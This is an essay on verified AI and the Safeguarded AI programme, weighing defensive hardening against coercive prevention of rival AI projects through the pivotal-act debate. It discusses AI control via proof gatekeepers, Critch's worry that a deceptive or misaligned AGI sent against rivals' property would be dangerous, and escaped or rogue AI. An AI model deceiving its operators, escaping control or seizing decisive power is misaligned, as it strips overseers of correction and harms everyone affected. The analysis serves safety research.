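# Defensive Hardening and Coercive Prevention as Aims of Verified AI

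## Verified AI and the two aims it might serve

Verified AI, also known as guaranteed-safe AI, is artificial intelligence that its operators deploy only with a checkable safety proof. The proof shows that, under a stated mathematical model of the world, the chance of a specified harm stays below a stated bound. Engineers work to comparable standards when they certify aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers of the most capable AI systems rely mainly on testing. They ask a model many questions, or have skilled people try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, and release it if little goes wrong. Testing can expose faults, but it cannot rule out those that nobody triggered.

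Some advocates of verified AI want it for more than safe products. They hope that powerful verified systems could bring a lasting end to the acute risk period, the time during which a single actor's unsafe AI could cause a global catastrophe. Ending this period is called stabilisation for short. One way to achieve it is to make computers, infrastructure and public health so hard to attack that a hostile AI could do only limited damage. The other is to stop other people from building dangerous AI. A proof of safety does not in itself guarantee that a system would confine itself to the first, gentler approach.

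### What the proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several research programmes under one definition with three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. For an AI controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the world model is a mathematical description of the grid and its surroundings, detailed enough to predict the effects of a given action in a given state. The specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability, for instance that hospitals keep their power in all but one winter in a thousand. The verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the controller meets the specification in the world the model describes.

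One can prove things about a controller without a world model, but only about how its outputs relate to its inputs, such as that it never issues a command above a certain voltage. Whether a command cuts power to a hospital depends on wires, weather and people, so a proof that it won't must include a description of them. In the formal version of the definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The set allows for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can responsibly assign probabilities to the possibilities, as with human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a class of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against all of them.

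They also grade verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and hold that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. Ordinary testing and automated searches for failures both fall well below level 8.

These guarantees hold only inside the model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware, which the proofs did not describe. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this dependence on the model. If the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification over n steps in the model will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, the guaranteed probability after a year (525,600 steps) is about 59%. The controller may be much safer than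 that, but the proof doesn't show it. To keep the model's contribution to the risk below one in ten thousand over the year, ε would have to be roughly two in ten billion.

The specification itself can fall short. A rule about hospitals, for example, leaves out people on ventilators at home. When people cannot define what they care about, they tend to specify a measurable proxy instead, and a capable optimiser may satisfy the proxy without achieving the goal it stood for.

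Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this well. The first is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model just puts them where others can inspect them. This seems right. The second is that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because it shows at most that such a model could exist inside an opaque neural network, while a trustworthy proof needs one that people can audit.

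### A bound on counterfactual harm

A worked specification appears in the first thesis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, offered as an example an upper limit of 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, on the probability that someone comes to harm who would have escaped it had the AI done nothing. In slightly simplified notation:

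P over ω [ there is a person v such that Harmed(v) when the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) when the AI does nothing ] < 10⁻⁴

ω is one complete specification of everything the world model leaves uncertain, such as a winter's storms, equipment failures and other chance events. For each ω, the model runs twice with the same weather, once with the AI in control and once with it idle. An ω counts against the AI only if at least one person is harmed in the run with the AI but not in the run without it.

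Suppose the grid controller faces a million equally likely winters. In 300 of them, a storm kills a patient whether or not the controller acts, so these don't count. In 5,000, the controller averts a blackout that would have killed someone, but it gets no credit for this. In 80, the controller cuts power to a house that would otherwise have kept it, and a resident dies. Eighty in a million is 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the controller passes. With 120 such winters it would fail, no matter how many lives it saved in the others.

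This rule is cautious. An AI that does nothing satisfies it, because the two runs are then identical, so any useful system needs a separate requirement that it perform its task. The rule limits the probability of a harmful event but not its size, so a winter with one extra death counts the same as a winter with a million. It also applies to each deployment separately. Ten thousand separately certified systems, each just within the limit and independent of the rest, would together have about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

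The comparison with doing nothing gives its oddest results in an acute risk period, because the bound restrains intervention less the worse the modellers expect things to go without it. Suppose they give even odds that somebody else's AI will kill everyone if the verified AI stays idle. In that half of the possibilities nobody would have escaped harm, so nothing the verified system does there can count against it (if Harmed is a plain yes or no). The whole allowance applies to the other half, where the system may cause harm with a probability of two in ten thousand, which is a small loosening. At 99% odds of catastrophe, that probability rises to one in a hundred.

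Much also depends on how someone defines "Harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues propose as a starting point that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of welfare and if an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Someone must still choose the default. The formula works equally well whether or not a company counts as harmed when it loses a data centre but no employee is hurt. Although the programme's aims have changed since the first version of the thesis, the second version, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps the do-nothing comparison as an example of a specification, but gives no figure.

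### The Open Agency Architecture and the gatekeeper

The link between proofs of this kind and the acute risk period is older than the ARIA programme. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early sketch of a system meant to help "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than those it removed. The system would keep three activities apart: learning a model of the world and eliciting what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. A top-level policy, limited in advance to perhaps some decades, would delegate work to narrower and shorter-lived AI systems. For an initial period, while it built infrastructure on a planetary scale, its safety score would depend only on the difference its own actions made, an idea close to the later do-nothing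 bound. The plan depends on unconfirmed hypotheses, including that people could fully understand a world model accurate enough for the purpose. Davidad expected any failure of a hypothesis to become apparent before deployment, so that the attempt would fail without causing a disaster. The sketch does not specify how the system would end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan, *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread in 2023, has the stakeholders choose the system's decisive task, and its examples range from "nanobots everywhere" to a very persuasive chatbot.

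In March 2024 davidad described the sketch as largely outdated by the ARIA thesis, which turns the same division of labour into a workflow called a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper lets an AI system act only after a checker has accepted a proof that the system meets its specification. First, AI models of roughly human ability help scientists write the world model and help affected groups agree on a specification. People review every change, as programmers review each other's code. A training process then produces a candidate system, and another AI, possibly far more capable than any human, searches for a proof that the candidate stays within the bound. A small, formally verified program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it, though they do have to trust the people who wrote and approved the world model and the specification. If the proof passes, the operators deploy the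 system and watch for signs that the world has departed from the model, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over.

### Hardening, coercion and agreement

What, then, might those people ask a powerful verified system to do about the acute risk period?

Verified AI might serve defensive hardening, which means making potential targets robust so that attacks by AI or with AI fail or do limited damage. A simple example is a firewall for a power grid. Its world model would describe the network and the processors, and would allow an attacker to send any sequence of messages. Its specification would be that no message outside a permitted list reaches the machines that control the grid. If the firewall were proven to meet this specification, an attacker could not get an unlisted message through, however cleverly it was composed. Bribing an engineer may still work, because the model does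 not include the engineer. Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar work. They want AI to replace existing software with bug-free versions, and they single out power grids, water supplies and dams as places where this would matter. The firewall does not need the attacker's permission, and it does not stop any developer from continuing to work on AI.

Coercive prevention means using force, sabotage, threats or compulsion to stop others from building or running dangerous AI. Suppose a government believes that a rival is close to completing an unsafe system, and uses its own verified AI to disable the rival's data centre. The specification might require at least a 95% probability that training at the site stops within a day and stays stopped for a year, and a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the operation physically injures anyone who would otherwise have been unhurt. The world model would need to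 cover the building, the people in it and anything else that uses the same power and cooling.

Agreed limits are restrictions on AI development that the restricted parties have accepted, along with the means of verification and the penalties. An example would be a treaty that caps the computation any signatory may use to train one AI system and gives inspectors access to the data centres. Verified AI could also help with such limits. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe using it to manage a computing centre under a specification that includes compliance with legal caps on computation. They point out that several nuclear treaties succeeded largely because each side could check that the other had not turned its nuclear activities to military use. A certificate that any party can check might serve a similar purpose, and Dalrymple's thesis describes a future in which states and companies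 use a common platform to verify that one another's AI systems comply with international norms.

### Why the proof does not choose

A verifier checks whether a given system satisfies a given specification in a given world model. Whoever writes the specification can state any aim as a task and add a limit on harm. If some system achieves the task within that limit, and the proof search finds a proof, the gatekeeper will let the system run. The firewall, the disabled data centre and the inspected cap all fit this form. In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple saw a substantial risk that a recipe for certifying systems against "arbitrary specifications" would be used for specifications on which the affected people had had too little say. He also warned that success in the machine-learning part of the programme would make misuse of AI considerably easier, even as it reduced accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues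 offer a political remedy, which is that the acceptable level of risk should "ideally" come out of collective deliberation, but a certificate would be just as valid if a single ministry had set the level on its own.

A single device can serve all three aims. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among the easier early products of their approach, AI chips that provably work only in certain places or that carry a remote kill-switch. If a data-centre owner holds the switch and uses it to halt a system that intruders have hijacked, the chip serves hardening. If the owner has signed a treaty that gives the switch to an inspectorate, the chip enforces an agreed limit. If a foreign government has ensured that only chips with the switch are on sale, and uses it despite the owner's protests, the result is coercive prevention. The proof about the chip is the same in every case, because it concerns the circuit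 and the signal, not who consented to what.

One might try to rule out all coercion by defining harm broadly enough to include the loss of a data centre, or any interference with another person's property. The specification would then forbid the attack on the rival, but it might also forbid a defender from disconnecting an infected company to save a city's power supply. Whoever writes the specification would have to decide whether to accept that consequence, and the verifier would enforce either decision.

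The method is not entirely neutral, because strict verification makes coercion harder to certify than hardening. A firewall runs mostly in software, which people can model well. An attack on a rival's data centre may lead a state or company to retaliate, and a world model that includes every response the rival might plausibly make has to include escalation to war. It is hard to see how a proof could then show that the chance of harm is below 10⁻⁴. But the strictness depends on the modellers, and a government set on the attack could commission a world model in which the rival backs down.

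The choice of aim therefore needs its own arguments, and hardening raises two main questions. The first is whether hardening escapes the standard objection to pivotal acts or only looks more innocent. A pivotal act is a decisive action, usually by one group with powerful AI, that changes the world's prospects of surviving AI. The second question is whether hardening alone can end the acute risk period for good, or whether lasting stability eventually requires stopping the people who would build dangerous AI anyway.

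## The objection to pivotal acts and what it turns on

The term "pivotal act" comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). He defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. At first "pivotal" also covered events that destroy the world, but since late 2021 it has covered only good ones, those that decisively secure a win or make one far more likely.

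The definition concerns the size of the effect and does not mention force, secrecy or a single actor. Yudkowsky illustrates the size with a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. He set the bar this high because he expected researchers to stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to do. For example, a machine that proves theorems is not pivotal just because it helps mathematics and mathematics helps alignment.

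Some of Yudkowsky's examples need no force. In one, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years to work on alignment for every day outside. Another is greatly enhancing human intelligence. A third, preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, is the most likely to involve force, and here he hopes for a temporary measure with acceptable collateral damage. He also asks which pivotal act would let designers build an AI that does only that act and is much safer because it is so limited. Davidad's sketch of a system that would end the acute risk period under a policy of limited duration can be read as an attempt to answer that question.

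Many people never read the definition of "pivotal act". A later post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, suggests that most of them learned the term from context after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Mayer (2023) complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* that many took the term to mean using AI to take over the world.

### Critch's argument against the intention

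In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch attacked one kind of pivotal act, in which a developer uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. By "forcibly" he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware without directly hurting anyone, and automated media campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means. He said that dozens of people had given him an argument for such a plan, which runs roughly as follows:

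Premise 1: AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully.

The second premise is that if the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.

Conclusion: The first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

Critch accepts both premises, though he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. He rejects the inference because it also assumes that nobody except the first group could or would stop the remaining projects, which he calls a fallacy. A company approaching AGI would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way. It could demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

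The rest of his case concerns the years before anyone acts. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors must hire people who will tolerate its hostility toward the rest of the world. These employees will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and newcomers who voice ordinary doubts are suspected of disloyalty. Some staff leave and tell others about the plan. Rivals then fear for their property, and even for their physical safety if a raid on their hardware goes wrong. They also expect the winner to gain some control over the future, so they take greater risks to finish first. If the laboratory does build its AGI, it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

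Critch also objects that the AGI itself might be deceptive or misaligned when its operators send it to invade other people's property. A gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple proposed might reduce that danger, but it would do little to reassure rivals, because a system proven to act precisely would still be sent to destroy their computers.

Critch opposes AGI developers planning to build and use devices that destroy hardware, but he does not object to force as such. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that could disable the computers of an irresponsible nation building AGI unsafely.

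### From acts to processes

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described what he would prefer. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path. In a pivotal act, one agent brings about such an outcome alone, while in a pivotal process many people and institutions each contribute part of it. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own jurisdictions, even though the resulting machinery might be identical.

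Critch thought a process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thought it would be easier, because it alarms fewer people and doesn't require a staff willing to attack other companies. He suggested that such people might endanger their own employer, since an employee with a private idea of the greater good could walk out with the AI on a thumb drive. He did not predict that humanity would manage the coordination. He also asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, because he was writing about how to reach an outcome, not which outcome to choose.

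### The replies

Many replies attacked his confidence in outsiders. Under the first post, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, brought up gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, despite alarming demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Wentworth expected AI to be harder to regulate, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and gain-of-function research offers no giant economic reward. Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else, conceded in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that even if people agreed about the risk, their response might well be totally unproductive.

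Wentworth partly retracted his comparison after about a year, writing that governments had moved at least slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, although he still did not expect a ban. One analogy was also weak support for a general prediction. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips at considerable cost, which showed that a government would intervene heavily in AI. But it did so to hold back a rival, whereas Critch needs joint action for safety. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* seems right that Critch's opponents had not committed a fallacy. They were more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions, and "humanity should do X" is not a plan for anyone that pessimistic.

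Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing its prospects with those of a joint effort. He judged that aiming to act alone makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after rivals have reacted, but gave no calculation for this strong claim. If a unilateral plan had a 10% chance of success, for example, a factor of a hundred would leave the joint plan with a 0.1% chance. Another commenter doubted that a lone laboratory could succeed at all. If it melted every GPU, the type of chip used to train most large AI systems, the commenter argued, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The laboratory would then have to defeat their armed forces and, in effect, govern the world. A defender of pivotal acts replied that melting the chips would count as pivotal only if something also prevented people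 from making new ones. To avoid a war, he suggested using propaganda, or nanomachines that seek out GPUs and are very hard to eradicate.

People also disagreed about how much harm the intention to carry out a pivotal act does. One commenter argued that AI developers already have more than enough reasons to race, so a rival's plan for a pivotal act would make little difference. That may be true of how fast they work, but Critch's argument also depends on companies fearing that a rival will physically destroy their computers, and ordinary competition doesn't cause that fear.

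Yudkowsky's sharpest reply concerned the immune system. He asked how it would monitor every computer in the world, what violence countries would face if they refused monitoring, and who would control the weapons. He said he had spoken of burning all GPUs to be frank that such measures are frightening, whereas Critch's process sounded gentle because Critch had left it vague. This is a good point, because if twenty states build the emitters instead of one company, the decision no longer belongs to one group, but a state that refuses to take part may still face the same pulse.

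Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, welcomed discussion of processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that such an act will be necessary should want people to think it through in advance. He added that extra participants bring delays and points of failure. A cautious project that takes on too many may reduce its own chance of causing a disaster while raising the chance that somebody else causes one. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested running emulations of the best human thinkers, which he considered less destructive than melting GPUs. Bensinger's call for candour is hard to reconcile with Critch's worry, because a laboratory that openly discusses shutting down its rivals will still frighten them, even if they give it some credit for honesty.

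None of these replies refutes Premise 2. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked why a safe leading project could not protect people while other projects carried on, for example by supplying vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked people, and helping rivals to reach agreements. The commenter later defended the idea but conceded that less cautious projects might overtake a leader that spends time and money on safety. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, held that better cybersecurity, coordination and resilience would probably not be enough. If Premise 2 is false, however, the first group could rely on defensive hardening instead of attacking anyone or waiting for the world's governments to act together. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly suggests that defensive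 AI could reduce the need for measures such as a global pause if it decisively favoured defence in the areas that matter.

### Five features that can occur apart

Whether hardening escapes Critch's objection depends on what is wrong with the forcible shutdown. That plan has at least five objectionable features, and other plans may share only some of them.

Critch stresses that a single group decides on the pivotal act, which is a separate issue from whether the act involves force. A programmer who publishes a fix for a faulty program decides alone but coerces nobody, and a council of fifty states might vote to use force, for example to destroy a data centre.

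The people affected by a pivotal act have not consented to it. One commenter on Critch's first post imagined a contract in which AI developers promise, in return for good treatment, to stop their own attempts at AGI if another signatory builds it first and asks them to. Signatories would then have consented in advance, and only developers who had refused to sign would be stopped against their will.

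Someone uses force or compulsion, including sabotage and threats. This can be true even if the target consented earlier, since a state may accept a treaty with penalties and then resist when it is penalized.

The plan is hidden from the people it would affect. A software company can harmlessly keep quiet about a flaw until it has a fix, but hiding a planned attack is worse because it gives the targets no chance to object or negotiate. Rivals who learn of the plan from a former employee also have good reason to wonder what else they haven't been told.

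A pivotal act gives whoever carries it out lasting power over others. A comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining control of the world forever and for preventing any other AGI from gaining it for the foreseeable future. The second may be much easier, and it need not make anyone a ruler. But anyone who has to keep preventing other AGIs from gaining control will need a lasting ability to watch other people and stop them.

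The harms Critch describes depend on different features of the plan. Rivals fear for their property because the plan involves force they have not agreed to. They race mainly because the winner would gain lasting power and could impose its own theory of safety on everyone. Secrecy worsens distrust inside the laboratory, because staff must wonder who will reveal the plan. A defensive purpose does not automatically remove any of these harms, and three cases show how much depends on the plan's details.

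### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory uses verified AI to rewrite the world's most common operating systems and encryption programs, then publishes the code and proofs for anyone to use, check and alter. The laboratory alone decides what to publish and which specification the software meets, but computer owners decide whether to install it, so those who do have consented. Some people lose by it without having agreed, mainly criminals and intelligence agencies that relied on the old flaws, though few would give the criminals a veto. The laboratory uses no force and keeps little hidden after publication. Before then, it could hold a private list of ways into everyone else's computers, because an AI that can prove the absence of flaws may also be good at finding them. The laboratory gains little lasting power if anyone can maintain the software, but if every computer accepts updates only from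 the laboratory, it gains power over the world without coercing anyone.

Suppose that an alliance hardens its own power grids, hospitals and military networks, and keeps the software secret so that its adversaries cannot use it. Its elected governments may have made the decision properly, with the usual indirect consent of their residents, but they have also decided something of great importance to countries outside the alliance. The alliance uses no force against those countries (compelling its own companies to take part is a separate matter), but they still lose something. Attackers may turn to them as softer targets. The alliance may also become able to attack without fearing retaliation, a concern about missile defences that helped lead the United States and the Soviet Union to limit them by treaty in 1972. Such hardening could give the alliance considerable power over others even though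 every component is purely defensive.

Finally, a laboratory or government could disable its rivals' AI projects by sabotage. It would make the decision alone and use force without the rivals' consent. It would probably hide the plan, because a warning would let the rivals move or protect their hardware. Since the rivals could rebuild, a lasting result would require continued surveillance and the ability to strike again.

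| Feature | Free verified software | Hardening one's own bloc | Disabling rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group decides | In part: users choose whether to install | Yes, for everyone outside the bloc | Yes |
| The affected have not consented | Mainly those who relied on the flaws | True of outsiders | Yes |
| Force or compulsion | No | Not against outsiders | Yes |
| Hidden plan | Not after publication | To a large extent | Usually |
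| Lasting power over others | Little, unless one group controls updates | Possibly a great deal | Yes, if the result is to last |

Neither of the first two cases involves force, because their purpose is defensive. The other features depend on who deploys the protection and whom it covers. If the alliance gave its software and the proofs to every country, its case would be close to the first. In the last case, if an international body disabled the data centre publicly, under rules the owner's government had signed, it would still be using force, but the decision would no longer belong to one group and the plan would not be secret.

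Free verified software has the fewest objectionable features, but it may not be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense. He has argued that no act mild enough to be this safe would prevent the catastrophe. An alliance that hardened only itself might change the world's prospects more, but Critch's point about intentions applies again. A rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate in two years has a reason to attack before then, or to deploy its own AI before it is safe.

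## The case for hardening as the aim

Between 2022 and 2026, the people who proposed verified AI narrowed their stated aim from ending the acute risk period to protecting software and critical infrastructure, partly because they came to expect less cooperation from others. The case for the narrower aim is strong, but adopting it means giving up part of the original promise.

### From planetary infrastructure to firewalls

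In 2022 davidad would have preferred AI that people could trust as they trust a virtuous person, but he feared that somebody would build AGI before anyone learned how to make it trustworthy. He thought the world needed an "anti-AGI defensive TAI" in the meantime (TAI is transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did). The word "defensive" did not settle whether this system would protect people from other AI or shut the other AI down. The rule that it would be scored only on the effects of its own actions covered just the initial period, when it would build planetary-scale infrastructure. This implies that afterwards its score would fall whenever one of the specified harms occurred, whoever had caused it, so it could improve its score by doing either.

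The plan looks more clearly defensive in the 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie. Most of the specification would be prohibitions, with a few clauses for the pivotal process the stakeholders had chosen. Davidad wanted to write the prohibitions in terms of boundaries, using a statistical concept called a Markov blanket. A person's Markov blanket is roughly the layer, such as the skin and the senses, through which anything outside must pass to affect what is inside. A bullet or a virus crosses it, so a system that guards boundaries could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics. It probably could not prevent deaths from cancer, because it would have to cross the boundary itself. Rivals would get some protection too, since they also have boundaries, but the plan still required a lot of them. The major AI laboratories would have to stop building ever larger models for at least a year, and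 davidad's roadmap included an international consortium by 2029.

Dalrymple stated the aim more explicitly in his 2024 thesis for ARIA. The programme would begin with useful demonstrations, such as balancing an electricity grid, to persuade scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical. These systems would then make civilisation resilient enough to reduce the risk from "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level. At his most ambitious, he hoped scientists would reach a consensus that this would take less than 15 years, and that guaranteed systems could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He used a simple game model to argue that rivals might then agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until the acute risk period was over, after which they could safely release its full potential.

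ARIA divided the work into tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. It planned to give a non-profit body £18 million for the machine learning and, according to its funding page, paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine learning part and moved the £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had thought he would more likely than not select none of the teams. The leading AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He now favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals along dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach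 them.

ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for AI in physical systems and turned the applications work towards cybersecurity. The earlier demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way than a general-purpose chatbot to give people access to powerful AI. ARIA explained on its programme page that rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

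Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026. In May she published a new thesis, and ARIA invited proposals for verified cybersecurity components. ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million of the programme's £59 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

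### What the 2026 aim leaves out

Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to timely international consensus on gatekeepers, which "has become less likely". The programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient. She does not claim that this will end the acute risk period, and she no longer writes of defending humanity against rogue AIs. She defines success narrowly, as producing credible demonstrations before the programme closes at the end of 2027. More broadly, she hopes other people will then use the tools to make formal proof cheaper and more common.

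Hardening could reduce the risk of catastrophe without ending it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an unsafe AI causing a global catastrophe is 2% a year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%. If hardening cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, the fifty-year figure would fall to about 10%. This would be an enormous achievement, but it would not end the acute risk period. To do that, people would have to keep pushing the yearly risk down or find a way to remove its source.

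The 2024 thesis had an endpoint, when people could safely release superhuman AI, but the 2026 thesis has no endpoint. This makes Ammann's claims easier to defend and check, because a firewall that stops attacks is worth having whatever happens elsewhere. But even if her programme meets all its goals, nobody could conclude that the danger had passed.

### Why harden

The best reason to choose hardening is that defenders can start without anyone's permission. A water company can install a verified firewall without a treaty, inspectors or a promise from a rival, and the firewall still works if talks between governments collapse. Coercive prevention doesn't require consent either, but its targets will resist it, whereas few governments would go to war to stop a foreign water company from securing its pumps.

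Defenders also don't have to find the dangerous project. Anyone who wants to stop unsafe AI by force must learn who is building it, and where, before it is finished. Suppose twenty groups could build it, and an intelligence service has a 95% chance of detecting each one in time, independently of the others. The chance that it detects all twenty is only about 36%, and it may also attack a harmless laboratory by mistake. Defenders face a similar problem, because an attacker can look for the weakest of many targets. But if they overlook one, the loss may be confined to a company or a city, provided they have kept their systems separate, whereas a single overlooked project could, on the assumptions behind the acute risk period, cause a global catastrophe.

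A good firewall blocks the same malicious message whether a criminal gang or an escaped AI sent it, so people who disagree about the dangers of AI can support the same work. A minister who regards rogue AI as science fiction may still pay to keep hospitals running through criminal attacks, and that protection is useful even if she is right about AI.

Hardening may more than pay for itself. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA put the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year. It attributed 30–40% of this to purely technical attacks, which do not rely on phishing, other deception of staff, or compromised suppliers, and concluded that a robust technical defence would be worth at least about £1 trillion a year. This figure is very rough, because it rests on an estimate of £5 trillion for 2020 and ignores attackers who would switch to bribery or phishing. Still, even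 a hundredth of it, £10 billion a year, is about 170 times the total budget of the Safeguarded AI programme. The savings would be spread over so many organisations that few would gain enough to pay for the proofs on their own, which is a good argument for public funding.

Hardening of this kind goes further than finding and repairing faults. Ammann (2026) argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that AI that finds software flaws helps attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders must then install repairs in old systems they can't easily switch off, and attackers exploit the delay. A proof that a program has no flaws of a given type would remove that opportunity. ARIA makes the stronger claim that "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out only by sending data to a machine, fundamentally favours the defender if people learn to produce such proofs on a large scale. The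 claim does not cover deceived employees, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers or physical leaks of information.

Ammann compares the task to the millennium bug, a flaw in the way older software stored dates. It did little damage in 2000 because thousands of teams had fixed their programs in advance. This is an encouraging example of what ordinary engineers can do together without a world government. But those engineers had a fixed deadline, as she acknowledges, and no opponent was looking for what they had missed.

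Once a defence exists, its makers can give it away. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and a hardened operating system or browser protects thousands of other systems that depend on it. By contrast, a state that shares its means of disabling data centres gives the recipient the ability to attack them too.

### Many contributions instead of one act

Free verified software may fall short of a pivotal act, but Christiano denied in 2022 that anyone needs to perform one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that aligned AI systems can reduce the period of risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively. This free energy includes insecure computers and profitable work that nobody is yet doing. If aligned systems have already secured the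 computers and taken the work, an escaped AI will probably have to grow more slowly, which gives people longer to notice it.

Small contributions can together reduce risk substantially. Ten measures that each removed a fifth of the remaining risk would cut the 2% yearly risk in the earlier illustration to about 0.2%, though none would be pivotal by Yudkowsky's standard. This assumes the measures work independently. If a superintelligence can find the one route defenders have left open, nine good defences may protect little better than none, and Christiano's argument is much weaker.

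Christiano also thought that the search for a single decisive act gives AI laboratories a bad idea of their job. A laboratory with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could impose anything else it liked, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. A company doesn't gain that kind of power by securing hospital software and publishing its alignment research.

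Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues made a related case for policy in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Governments usually try to manage AI risks by influencing which systems developers build and how those systems spread. This approach becomes harder as more developers can build advanced AI, and it obstructs good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend complementing it with adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent.

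Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Police might prevent an attack on a city's water supply by arresting people who sell the tools for it. A firewall might defeat the attack. If the attack succeeded, stored water and hand-operated valves would help the city cope. Verified AI contributes mainly to the firewall, and a city that spent its whole budget on proofs would neglect the cheaper protection of a water tank. Bernardi and colleagues also discuss loss of control to AI decision-makers. Hardening offers little help if people hand over their decisions voluntarily, because there is no attack to repel.

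### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has turned the preference for defence into a broader political programme. He calls it d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, rather than all technologies. These include resilient physical infrastructure, protection against pandemics, cybersecurity, and tools that help people recognise false information. His examples include air filters, vaccines and cryptographic proofs. Buterin likes defence partly because it reduces the need for a central authority to decide who is good and who is dangerous. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains have made it hard to conquer, as a place where natural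 defences favoured free and decentralised government.

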